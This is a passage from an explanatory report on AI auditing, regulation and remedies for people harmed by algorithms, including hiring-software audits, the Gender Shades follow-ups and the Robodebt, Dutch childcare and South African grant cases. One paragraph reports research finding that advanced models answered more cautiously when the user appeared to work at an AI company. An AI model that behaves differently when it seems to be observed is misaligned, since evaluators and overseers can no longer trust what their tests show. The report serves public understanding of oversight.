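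The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, but it declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about. Timko and Schmidt report this refusal, and their firm, which sells bias audits, would gain from stricter enforcement. The refusal is still a serious weakness. Applicants rarely know enough to complain, so enforcement that waits for complaints will miss most violations.

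The law was still in force in August 2026, when *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) described it alongside newer state laws. Connecticut borrowed its notice requirements, but not its compulsory audits, for a law that takes effect in October 2027. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned the use of AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment, so employers are responsible for the results whether or not anyone audits the tool.

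Enforcement in New York may now improve. The department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who led consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, and the mayor has given it more money and staff. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, lists algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. But consumer pricing and subscriptions are also priorities, and they affect many more voters.

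### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in India, had a much older system of compulsory audits with similar incentives. From 1996, factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire and pay auditors, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator. The regulator had to recertify auditors every two years, an auditor could not work for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors caught filing inaccurate reports could lose their certificates. Yet factories could buy an audit for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), less than it cost to take the measurements properly, so some auditors were evidently not taking them all.

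Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to hire a private auditor. They randomly chose half of the plants for the new system, which had four parts:

1. Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
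3. A separate technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random sample of each auditor's measurements. The auditors knew that there was a 20 per cent chance of such a back-check.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate, judged by the back-checks.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported that a plant was within the legal limit, often just within it. Under the new system, that share fell by 23 percentage points, to roughly 6 per cent. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. Their honesty evidently depended on whom they worked for and who checked them, so replacing a few bad auditors would not have been enough.

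The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If pollution followed a bell curve, that would move a plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, which could include closure, for plants far above the limit.

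This evidence is unusually good because the researchers assigned plants at random, checked the auditors against independent measurements, and measured the pollution itself. But they introduced the four parts together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. There is weaker, non-randomized evidence that the accuracy payments helped in the second year. The researchers caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

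| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether a system or plant needs an audit | The state, by fixed criteria | The state, by fixed criteria | In practice, the employer |
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random assignment | The employer |
| Who pays the auditor | The plant | A central fund | The employer |
| Who checks the audits | Hardly anyone | A separate agency, for a random sample | The city, for 32 companies in two years |
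| Is there a limit the audited organisation must meet? | Yes | Yes | Not under this law |

New York could fairly easily choose and pay auditors the way Gujarat's new system did, by collecting a fee from every employer that uses hiring software and assigning the auditors itself. These changes alone would probably achieve much less than they did in Gujarat, because a New York employer could still say that its tool was not covered, and an honest audit would not require it to change a biased tool.

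### Checking an audit when nobody agrees on the measurement

Back-checks worked in Gujarat because two people could measure the same pollutant at the same place within a few weeks and expect similar readings. Some AI audits can be checked in the same way. A second auditor with an employer's records could recalculate every impact ratio, and a large difference would show that someone had made a mistake or cheated. The welfare model's false positive rate is harder to check, because two careful auditors might disagree about whether a claimant who misread a confusing form was honest.

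Checking whether a companion chatbot is safe for lonely people is harder still, because there is no agreed unit of harm and a model may not behave the same way twice. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) that researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, gave advanced models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be from an AI company. Two honest auditors could therefore get different results, and the one who seemed more like a company insider might see more cautious answers.

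Paying auditors for agreement could even do harm in such cases. If two auditors earn a bonus whenever their findings match, the safest choice for both is to use the same familiar test, and their matching reports could both miss the harms that matter.

A better check might be to plant a fault. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could give the city's auditor a copy of the welfare model that the regulator had secretly altered to add points for a foreign bank account. If the auditor passed it, the regulator would know that the audit was inadequate without having to define a perfect audit. This could reveal careless auditors as well as dishonest ones. But an auditor could become good at finding the kinds of faults regulators plant and still miss others.

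Back-checks would also have to be more frequent for AI than they were in Gujarat. If each false reading has a 20 per cent chance of being checked, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has an 89 per cent chance of at least one check (1 − 0.8¹⁰). At the same rate, an AI auditor who does only three audits a year and falsifies all of them has a 49 per cent chance. Where audits are few and each affects thousands of people, a regulator could check every one.

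### What developers and outsiders report

The auditors so far have mostly been contractors. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compares developers' own evaluations of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which many other systems rely, with those of outsiders. It covers 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model and 248 evaluations from after release. Outsiders produced 211 of the post-release evaluations and developers produced 17. The other 20 came from developers who tested their own models alongside other companies' models.

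The researchers scored each source on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of the people who prepare data and moderate content. Developers' reports were sparse and often superficial, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact was declining. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. But only developers could report authoritatively on where their data came from, what the model cost and how they treated their content moderators. In interviews, developers said these disclosures were a low priority unless they helped people adopt the product or a rule required them.

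The comparison is somewhat unfair to developers, because Reuel and colleagues included outsiders' papers only if they had passed peer review, while a developer's report could be a blog post. The study also covers models before anyone puts them to a particular use, so it can't show who checks welfare or hiring systems. Still, the choice of sources alone doesn't easily explain the division between the subjects. Outsiders can test a public model for bias without permission, but they can't learn from its answers how much a content moderator was paid.

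### When insiders see more

A company's own auditors have better access than any outsider. They can examine a system before release, read the incident reports and ask a colleague why she chose a particular dataset. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Outsiders who don't know which questions to ask may read documents for months and still miss something an employee could quickly explain.

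Internal auditors sometimes get results, too. In 2021 Twitter published its own findings about bias in its image-cropping algorithm and stopped using it. But internal auditors can lose their jobs for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work. Twitter dissolved its ethics and accountability team after Elon Musk took over the company, and Microsoft laid off its whole AI ethics and society team in March 2023.

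An internal auditor's better access outweighs her dependence on the organisation when the fault hurts the organisation, because it then wants the fault found. If a city's welfare fraud model misses obvious fraud, the city loses money, and its managers will welcome an internal report saying so. But if the model flags hundreds of honest people, they suffer most of the harm, and correcting the error may mean the city has to repay suspended benefits and defend lawsuits. Claimants shouldn't rely on an internal audit to expose that kind of error unless someone outside can check it. Internal audits are still worth doing, particularly before a system goes into use, because they can prevent harm that an outside audit would only discover later. They would be more useful to outsiders if the law required organisations to keep the findings, so that a regulator could later see who knew about a fault.

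Some AI companies have suggested getting both advantages by placing outsiders inside the company. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed giving outside evaluators the right to publish their findings and about as much access as the company's own risk teams have. The company could remove sensitive passages, but not merely because they were unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", because auditors who work and drink with the staff may become reluctant to criticise them. That danger is real, but the auditors in Gujarat became more truthful while keeping their ties to industry. Short postings would give evaluators less time to form loyalties, and they would have less reason to please the company if someone else chose and paid them.

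### Six companies promise to hire auditors

In December 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the month. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), they also promised to form internal safety teams and announce a timetable for technical controls by the same date. By the end of January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

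The pledges are voluntary. Each company is to hire its own auditor, which makes these second-party audits, and could meet its first deadline by signing a contract on 31 December with the most lenient firm it can find. The pledges set no deadline for finishing the audits or publishing the findings. The companies' own standards for safety controls are due a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so what the auditors should measure is also unsettled.

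The White House could change the incentives without waiting for better tests. The six companies could pay into a common fund, and someone they don't control could assign the auditors and receive their reports directly. Few people are qualified to examine such models, so auditors could not be chosen entirely at random, and many of the best candidates will have worked for one of the six. Even so, an auditor has much less to lose by reporting a failure if she is paid regardless of what she finds and the company can't replace her.

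## Whether findings change the systems

The hypothetical city's auditor reports that the welfare model flags honest claimants in one group twice as often as those in another. The city could withdraw the model, pay the company to retrain it, hire a more lenient auditor next year, or change nothing. Its choice will depend on who else reads the report and what they can do to the city if it ignores them.

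### The companies that Gender Shades named

The best-known attempt to measure what happens after an audit concerns software that classifies faces in photographs as male or female. Gender Shades, a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in February 2018, tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii on photographs of members of parliament. The photographs included fairly even numbers of men and women and of lighter and darker faces. All three products made the most mistakes on women with darker skin.

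The companies had received the paper, without company names, in December 2017. IBM released a new version of its product after 66 days, and Microsoft and Megvii released theirs after about 190 days. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). The gap in the table is the difference between the highest and lowest error rates among the groups.

| Company | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
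|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |

Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not named. Kairos was wrong 6.6 per cent of the time overall and 22.5 per cent of the time on women with darker skin. For Amazon, the rates were 8.7 and 31.4 per cent. The auditors had not shared the photographs with any company, so the three companies named in the first audit could not have improved their results by training on them.

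This suggests that naming companies works, but it doesn't prove it. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving just as fast from a worse start. With only five companies, the three named ones would take the top three places one time in ten even if naming made no difference and every ranking were equally likely. The named companies' products also made so few mistakes on lighter-skinned men to begin with that almost any improvement had to come from other groups, so the fact that they improved most on the women they had failed most badly is weak evidence that naming worked.

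Amazon's later results make coincidence less likely. *Saving Face* (2020) describes a test on photographs of celebrities, done after Raji and Buolamwini had named Amazon. By then, the gap between lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women was only 0.5 percentage points for Amazon and 0.25 for Microsoft. For Clarifai, another supplier, it was 19.1 points, similar to the gaps in the original audit. The two tests used different photographs, so Amazon's figures aren't strictly comparable, but the choice of photographs can't easily explain a fall from about 30 points to less than one.

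*Saving Face* also found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps on guessing gender, the task on which auditors had publicly embarrassed them. Companies may be fixing only what the auditor measured. The company behind the welfare model could likewise even out the flags between the two groups in the auditor's report while the model kept flagging too many people over 35.

### When a repair leads to wider use

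Some critics object that making such tools more accurate can do harm, because people use an accurate tool more. Suppose a police force runs 1,000 face recognition searches a year, and one in 100 points to the wrong person, so 10 innocent people come under suspicion. The supplier then reduces the error rate to one in 500, and the force trusts the tool enough to run 10,000 searches. Now 20 innocent people a year come under suspicion. A correct match can also do harm, for example if the police are identifying people at a peaceful protest.

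The arithmetic is sound, but it is unclear how often this happens. The follow-up studies measured error rates, not the number of searches run before and after the repairs. The repairs also didn't end the argument about police use. In June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to American police forces. By then Microsoft had almost closed the gap that Gender Shades found. An auditor worried about wider use can still publish the error rates, but she should say in the same report which uses she would oppose even if the errors disappeared.

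### Which auditors get results

Gender Shades may be an unusually successful audit. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) examines what audits usually achieve. It reviews 341 academic papers from computing conferences between 2018 and 2022 and compares them with the work of journalists, civil society groups, law firms, consultancies and government bodies. For each, it records why the auditors did the work, how they did it, and what changed as a result. It defines change broadly, including news coverage of a harm that people had overlooked.

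They concluded that only some audits lead to accountability and that journalists had the most impact. After reporting by ProPublica and another American news outlet, The Markup, the US Department of Justice made Facebook stop using one of its targeting tools for housing advertisements, and an algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients for liver transplants was abolished. Campaigners and lawyers working for people who had been harmed were also effective. Foxglove, a British legal non-profit, helped to reverse the use of an algorithm to grade school-leavers' exams and to stop the Home Office using one to sort visa applications.

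The effects of audits by academics and most consultancies were often unclear. HireVue, which sells hiring software, paid a consultancy to audit its assessments and later stopped analysing applicants' faces. But by then a campaign group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), had complained to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law.

Birhane and colleagues think academics often stop too early. Among the papers that audited a particular product or model, about a third mentioned bias in the abstract, but only 14 per cent mentioned accountability. The auditors who got results tended to name a target, demand something specific and work with the people affected. If a report recommends that the city stop using house moves as a signal of fraud by March, a councillor can ask in April whether it has. A recommendation for "further attention to fairness" is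 too vague to follow up in this way.

The comparison is rather unfair to academics, though. Birhane and colleagues searched conference proceedings for academic papers, which brought in forgettable ones, but for journalism they examined two of the most prominent outlets. The average paper was always likely to look weak beside ProPublica's work. Journalists also tend to start from tips, so they look at systems that somebody already suspects. And academics can get results when they take their findings to someone able to act on them, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the maker of the hospital algorithm. The advice to be specific and find allies still seems worth following, since it takes an auditor little effort.

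### Why organisations give a system up

*Automating Public Services* (Joanna Redden and colleagues, 2022) studies consequences by working backwards from 61 automated systems that public bodies had paused or cancelled. Common reasons included officials' doubts about whether a system worked, legal action, critical press coverage and protests. For the claimants' association, this suggests that evidence of waste may persuade the city to act sooner than evidence of unfairness. If the model sends investigators to hundreds of honest people, it also wastes the investigators' time, which will concern the finance director.

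But a list of cancelled systems can't show how often criticism fails. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied 40 systems that critics wanted gone, of which 24 had been abandoned and 16 were still in use. They describe six phases, which can repeat or come out of order: discovery of a problem, diagnosis, dissemination of the evidence, dialogue with the owner, a decision, and the "death" of the system.

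One of their cases is from Arkansas, where an algorithm cut the hours of home care that disabled people received through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Nobody in the state could explain to one recipient why their hours had been cut. The recipient asked the state to turn the algorithm off and go back to human assessors. Officials resisted, and the state gave up the algorithm only three years later, after press attention, the involvement of legal advocates and a court ruling. Other owners abandoned their systems within hours of harm being discovered.

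Johnson and colleagues list several factors that seem to affect whether findings change a system, including whether the public knows about the system and can try it, how visible the criticism is, what regulation applies and who the system is marketed to. It is much easier to embarrass the operator of a public chatbot than the operator of a welfare model, because anyone can post a screenshot of a terrible reply.

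The figure of 24 out of 40 does not mean that 60 per cent of campaigns succeed. The researchers needed cases with enough public documentation to build a timeline, and campaigns that nobody noticed leave very little documentation. They also warn that owners may have had unstated reasons for their decisions, such as pressure from shareholders. A city could say it had listened to claimants when its real reason was that the software company had doubled the price.

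Abandoning a system in one place also may not end its use elsewhere. Dozens of American police departments used PredPol, a program that predicts where crimes will happen, and some dropped it while others kept it. If the hypothetical city cancels its contract, the company can sell the same model to another city, where claimants would have to discover the problem again. Only a body with authority over the company, or over all the cities, can prevent that.

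### Who can order a change

Gansky and McDonald argue in *CounterFAccTual* that researchers on algorithmic fairness tend to assume such a body exists. They examine proposals to attach detailed documentation, similar to nutrition labels, to datasets and models. These proposals rely on developers becoming more careful, buyers refusing bad products, or injured people using the documents in court. Gansky and McDonald think that the profit motive discourages developers from taking more care, that suppliers' secrecy prevents buyers from identifying bad products, and that the courts and agencies meant to help injured people are already struggling.

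They go further and say that producing even fair and transparent systems for important decisions, without working routes to justice, is a choice to ignore reality. That seems too strong as a criticism of auditing, because a regulator who does decide to act needs evidence. But it is worth asking any auditor who will be obliged to read the findings.

In the UK, the welfare model would fall under at least two existing regulators. Officials told the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, that the Information Commissioner's Office covers any use of personal data, from training a model to running an app on somebody's phone, and that the Equality and Human Rights Commission covers discrimination. Birhane and colleagues cite two examples of the Information Commissioner using its powers. It fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data, and it ordered Clearview AI,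 a face recognition company, to stop processing the data of people in the UK. A similar order against the city would in effect stop it from using its model.

According to Computer Weekly, these regulators told the committee that a lack of capacity and resources held them back more than any shortage of legal powers, and that much of their enforcement is reactive as a result. They also cannot refuse a new AI product or require approval for it in advance. They therefore mostly act after someone has complained, and few claimants know enough to complain.

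The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) calls for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator, as well as extra funding. It describes the law as "patchy and confused" and says that no single body co-ordinates the regulation of AI. The committee also objects that powerful developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which are often worse placed to prevent harm.

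For the most advanced general-purpose models, the UK has almost the opposite problem. Its AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, has staff who can test these models expertly, but it is not a regulator. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. Three of them bear directly on whether findings have consequences:

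- No law entitles the government to examine a model, so the institute relies on companies to let it in.
- Nobody independent has to verify what a company says about the safety of its model.
- The government lacks the power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

If the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe, the company can go ahead. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, had made a similar complaint in July. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the group wants a regulator that can compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when harm appears.

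The government has so far responded with principles, which do not by themselves give anyone the power to stop a model. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) is a transcript in which the Prime Minister told MPs on 30 November that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing risks, perhaps from inside the companies. He also wants developers to report incidents quickly. He presented these principles as the start of an international conversation. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report.

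Some of these committees blame too little money and others too little law, but they are mostly discussing different systems, so both can be right. A new power to halt advanced models would not help a claimant whose complaint is waiting for an overworked equality lawyer. If a company had refused the AI Security Institute access, hiring more equality lawyers would not change that.

### Laws that arrive late or shrink

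The EU has passed the kind of law the British committees want. Under its AI Act, national authorities will be able to demand a high-risk system's documentation and training data, and in some circumstances its source code. They will also be able to order its withdrawal if it breaks the rules. But most of the duties they will enforce do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the duties for systems used in hiring, credit and welfare from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

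Some delay was defensible, because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were not ready, and rules are hard to enforce when nobody knows how to follow them. But if a European city wrongly flags 490 people a year, it will wrongly flag about 650 in the extra 16 months. Data protection and discrimination law still give its claimants some protection in the meantime, but those laws weren't written with such systems in mind.

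In 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive law on high-risk AI, but it later weakened and delayed the law. As passed, the law would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and to tell the state's Attorney General within 90 days of learning that a system had discriminated. An auditor's finding could have started that 90-day period. More than 100 companies and organisations hired lobbyists to shape the bill, and legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026.

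Colorado's original AI Act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, a law firm's guide for companies, explains that the new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments but still requires disclosure and record-keeping, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) gives the starting date as 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

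Only the Attorney General can enforce the new law. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* criticises this, along with the exemptions for many industries likely to use such tools. The old law also left enforcement to the Attorney General, so losing the duty of care matters more. Under the old law, an auditor who showed that a lender's tool was biased could have helped to prove a breach. From January, a lender that sends the required notices and keeps the required records may well comply with the new law however biased its tool is, and the Attorney General would have to rely on older discrimination law.

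### Using the powers that exist

An agency can sometimes act under existing law. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices of almost any kind. In 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for surveillance, after the company's system wrongly identified customers as shoplifters.

In October 2026 the commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Courts can enforce a subpoena, unlike a researcher's request for access. But a subpoena is only the start of an inquiry, and the commission has not yet shown that either company broke the law. Its use of subpoenas also depends on the priorities of whoever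 runs it. And because the commission polices businesses, it is more likely to act against the company that sold the welfare model than against the city.

### Does the threat of scrutiny do most of the work?

Defenders of scrutiny can object that counting the systems that changed after an audit misses scrutiny's main effect. A company that expects an audit may test its model more carefully and fix faults in advance, and no study of published audits will include those faults. A low count could therefore mean either that audits failed or that the prospect of them had already led companies to fix faults.

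Counting only the models fixed after an audit could greatly understate the effect of auditing. Suppose 1,000 cities use welfare models and 400 of the models are unfair. A regulator audits a tenth of the cities at random and finds 40 unfair models, and half of those cities fix theirs, which makes 20 visible successes. Now suppose the prospect of an audit leads 100 of the 400 cities with unfair models to fix them beforehand. The regulator then finds 30 of the remaining 300, and 15 of those cities fix theirs. Visible successes fall from 20 to 15, even though the number of repaired models rises from 20 to 115.

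Scrutiny can deter people in other fields, as it did the most polluting factories in Gujarat once their auditors reported honestly. The evidence from AI is less encouraging. Raji and Buolamwini tested Amazon and Kairos more than six months after the press first reported Gender Shades, which is about as long as Microsoft and Megvii took to release new versions. Both companies could see what had happened to their competitors, and Kairos had commented publicly on the study, yet both still had high error rates for darker-skinned women. Clarifai had a similar problem in the test reported in 2020. If fear of being audited next influenced these companies, it did so slowly. But the auditors could threaten them only with bad publicity, so the companies' behaviour is weak evidence of what a regulator with the power to fine them could achieve.

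A regulator could test the deterrence argument by randomly splitting 200 cities that use welfare models into two halves. It would tell cities in the first half that they have a 50 per cent chance of an audit next year, and cities in the second that they have a 5 per cent chance. Before any audit began, it would collect counts of how many honest people each model had flagged in each demographic group. If the models in the first half had improved more, the threat of an audit must have caused the difference, because no audits had started. Where a lottery is politically impossible, a law that takes effect a year earlier in some regions than in others would allow a rougher comparison. Internal records showing that engineers fixed a fault because an audit was due would also help.

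The regulator would have to watch for cities that avoided the audit without treating anyone better. A city might declare that its model only advises staff, much as New York employers can decide that Local Law 144 doesn't cover their tools. The test would therefore have to track outcomes for claimants in all 200 cities, including those that say they no longer have a model.

Until somebody does this, the undercount could be very large or close to zero. The number of visible successes isn't a reliable minimum, because some of those systems would have changed anyway.

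Deterrence also depends on the penalties behind it. Suppose it would cost a Colorado lender $300,000 to comply with the new law, and that it has turned away 490 people without the notices they were due. It reckons on a 10 per cent chance that anyone will investigate and, if so, a 50 per cent chance of the maximum penalty. If a court treated the whole episode as one violation, the expected penalty would be

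0.1 × 0.5 × $20,000 = $1,000,

and the lender would save money by ignoring the law. If the court counted each of the 490 people separately, the expected penalty would be $490,000, and it would be cheaper to comply.

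## Remedies for people who have been harmed

Suppose the hypothetical city wrongly suspended a woman's payments for three months. She needs the missing payments and may also need compensation for what followed, such as late fees, an eviction or an illness.

The payments are easier to get, because she can appeal against the suspension without mentioning the model. If her bank statements show that she was entitled to benefits, it doesn't matter why the city doubted her. But a successful appeal usually gives her only what she should already have had. To get compensation, she generally has to prove that somebody wronged her and that the wrong caused her loss.

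### What a claimant has to prove

*Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) describes three legal routes to compensation. Under fault-based liability, the victim must show how careful the defendant should have been, that the defendant was less careful than that, and that this caused the damage. Under product liability, the victim must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Under strict liability, the victim only has to show that a risk for which the law holds the defendant responsible has come about.

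Few places impose strict liability for a fraud score, so the woman would probably have to prove fault or a defect. She would first have to show that the city used a model on her, which she may have no way of knowing.

The company promised the city few errors, not none, so showing that the model was wrong about her isn't enough. She needs evidence about how the model treats people in general, and that evidence belongs to the city and the company. She also needs a standard to compare the evidence with, such as the tests a careful developer would have run, and there may be no agreed standard.

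Damage is the simplest step to prove for a claimant who knows which payments she missed. It is much harder for a job applicant rejected by a hiring filter. He may never learn that a person would have read his application without the filter, and he can't show that he would have got the job.

The hardest thing to prove is usually that the AI system caused the harm. Fernández Llorca and colleagues attribute this to four features of some AI systems: they learn correlations rather than causes, people can't see how they work, they behave unpredictably in new situations, and some continue to learn while in use. Suppose an expert finds that the welfare model gives too much weight to foreign bank accounts. The woman has one, but she has also moved house three times, and the expert may be unable to say which fact led to her score. If the company has retrained the model since, the version that scored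 her may no longer exist. The city can also argue that the model didn't cause the harm, because a member of its fraud team read her file and decided to suspend the payments.

Fernández Llorca and colleagues argue that these problems can remain even if the defendant hands over its documents, training data and logs. Their examples, which are cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in schools, mainly involve physical damage. Compared with an expert investigating a drone crash, a welfare claimant's expert has the advantage of being able to rerun the claim without the foreign account and see whether the model still flags it. This works only if the city has kept the right version of the model, so a law requiring cities to keep every version would help claimants at little cost.

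Another solution is to shift the burden of proof, so that a court would presume the model caused the suspension unless the city proved otherwise. The city would sometimes pay for harm it did not cause because its records were inconclusive. But it could avoid this by keeping better records, which claimants have no control over.

### Three benefit systems that failed

Some governments have shifted the burden of proof onto claimants. In a scheme called Robodebt, which began in 2015, the Australian government compared people's benefit records with their annual income from tax data. It divided the annual figure evenly between the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for six months and truthfully reported no income. The software would assume that she had earned A$500 every fortnight, including those when she had no job, and calculate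 that she had been overpaid. She would then have to find old payslips to prove that she owed nothing.

A tribunal member ruled in March 2017 that averaging could not establish a debt. The department did not bring an appeal, which would have risked a binding ruling, and kept sending debt notices to other people. The tribunal did not publish decisions of that kind, so outsiders could not easily learn of the ruling. The government did not concede until November 2019, in a Federal Court test case brought by Deanna Amato. It had put her tax refund towards a claimed debt of more than A$2,700, which it recalculated as less than A$2 after she sued.

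Australia's Robodebt scheme raised unlawful debts against about 433,000 people. The government refunded what it had collected and in 2021 settled a class action for a further A$112 million, an average of less than A$300 each before legal costs. A royal commission later published evidence that officials had received warnings about the scheme's legality, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. When people settled in 2021, they had not seen much of the evidence that made their claims valuable.

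The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents receiving childcare benefits as fraudsters. From 2013, it chose which applications to check using a machine-learning model that gave applicants without Dutch nationality a higher risk score. The Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory in 2020. But the model only selected applications. Officials could demand back a whole year's benefits over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, and the highest administrative court upheld that harsh reading of the law until 2019. Officials also stopped payments to parents because they suspected the parents' childcare agency.

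A parents' lawyer, the national ombudsman, journalists and a few members of parliament gradually exposed the scandal. The government resigned over it in January 2021. The state has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and pays each at least €30,000, though many waited years for a decision.

South Africa's case is still in the courts. The country's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about $23, to people with almost no income. *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley and published by Wits University, explains that regulations from April 2022 allowed only online applications and often treated the results of automated checks as final. The checks compared an applicant's bank account and government records with the income limit. A deposit could count as income even if it was a loan or money received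 for someone else. May (2026) reports in *A peak behind South Africa's digitalised grants system* that banks do part of this work under contract.

The number of SRD grant recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, when the government put the target group at about 18.3 million. Faulty checks can't account for the whole fall, because the 2022 regulations also tightened the income limit. But the campaigners who sued the government say that the databases wrongly exclude people 33 per cent of the time and that 99 per cent of appeals fail (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). If a third of the people who appeal have been wrongly excluded, about 330 of every 1,000 appeals should succeed, but on the campaigners' figures only 10 do. Both figures come from one side of a lawsuit, and people who appeal may differ from those who don't, but neither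 point easily explains such a large gap.

The High Court in Pretoria ruled on 23 January 2025 that several of the regulations were unconstitutional. Wits University's *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants* (2026), written by lawyers who have since joined the case in support of safeguards, gives the income limit as R624 a month. The court ordered the government to raise that limit, progressively increase the grant and accept applications in person.

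The government appealed, and an appeal normally suspends such an order. *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that at the hearing on 25 August 2026, judges questioned whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online, and the Treasury warned that expanding the grant could cost up to R139 billion a year. Three months later the court had not ruled. The government was holding back its plan for a permanent replacement until the judgment, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026).

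| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | South African grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software did | Spread annual income evenly over the year | Chose applications for officials to check | Compared bank and government records with an income limit |
| Machine learning? | No | Yes, for part of the process | Not in the checks described in court |
| Who exposed the harm | Claimants, welfare lawyers and a tribunal member | A lawyer, the ombudsman, journalists and members of parliament | Campaign groups, through a lawsuit |
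| Time to correction | Over four years until the government conceded | About seven years from the model's introduction to general compensation | Over four years since the 2022 regulations, and not finished |
| People affected | About 433,000 | More than 40,000 recognised parents | Unknown, but possibly millions |
| What they received | Refunds, A$112 million and a promised A$475 million | At least €30,000 per recognised parent | Nothing yet under the ruling |

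Machine learning had only a partial role in one of these cases, though critics of AI often cite them. The fault in Robodebt was about as easy to prove as such a fault can be, because it was the same for everyone and anyone with a calculator could have found it. Stopping the scheme still took more than four years. This is strong evidence that governments can resist correction even when the method is simple, and a reason to expect slower remedies when a model's faults differ from person to person. But it provides little evidence that machine learning treats claimants worse than fixed rules or officials do.

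Human review would have helped some of these people. *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights* (Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa, 2026) argues that automated checks miss the context of informal work, and a caseworker could have asked what a deposit was for. But Dutch parents dealt with human officials, who were often the ones demanding the money back.

### Suing the company that made the software

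In February 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, an American company whose software many large employers use to handle job applications. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and that every employer rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1.50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied, which suggests that nobody had read his application.

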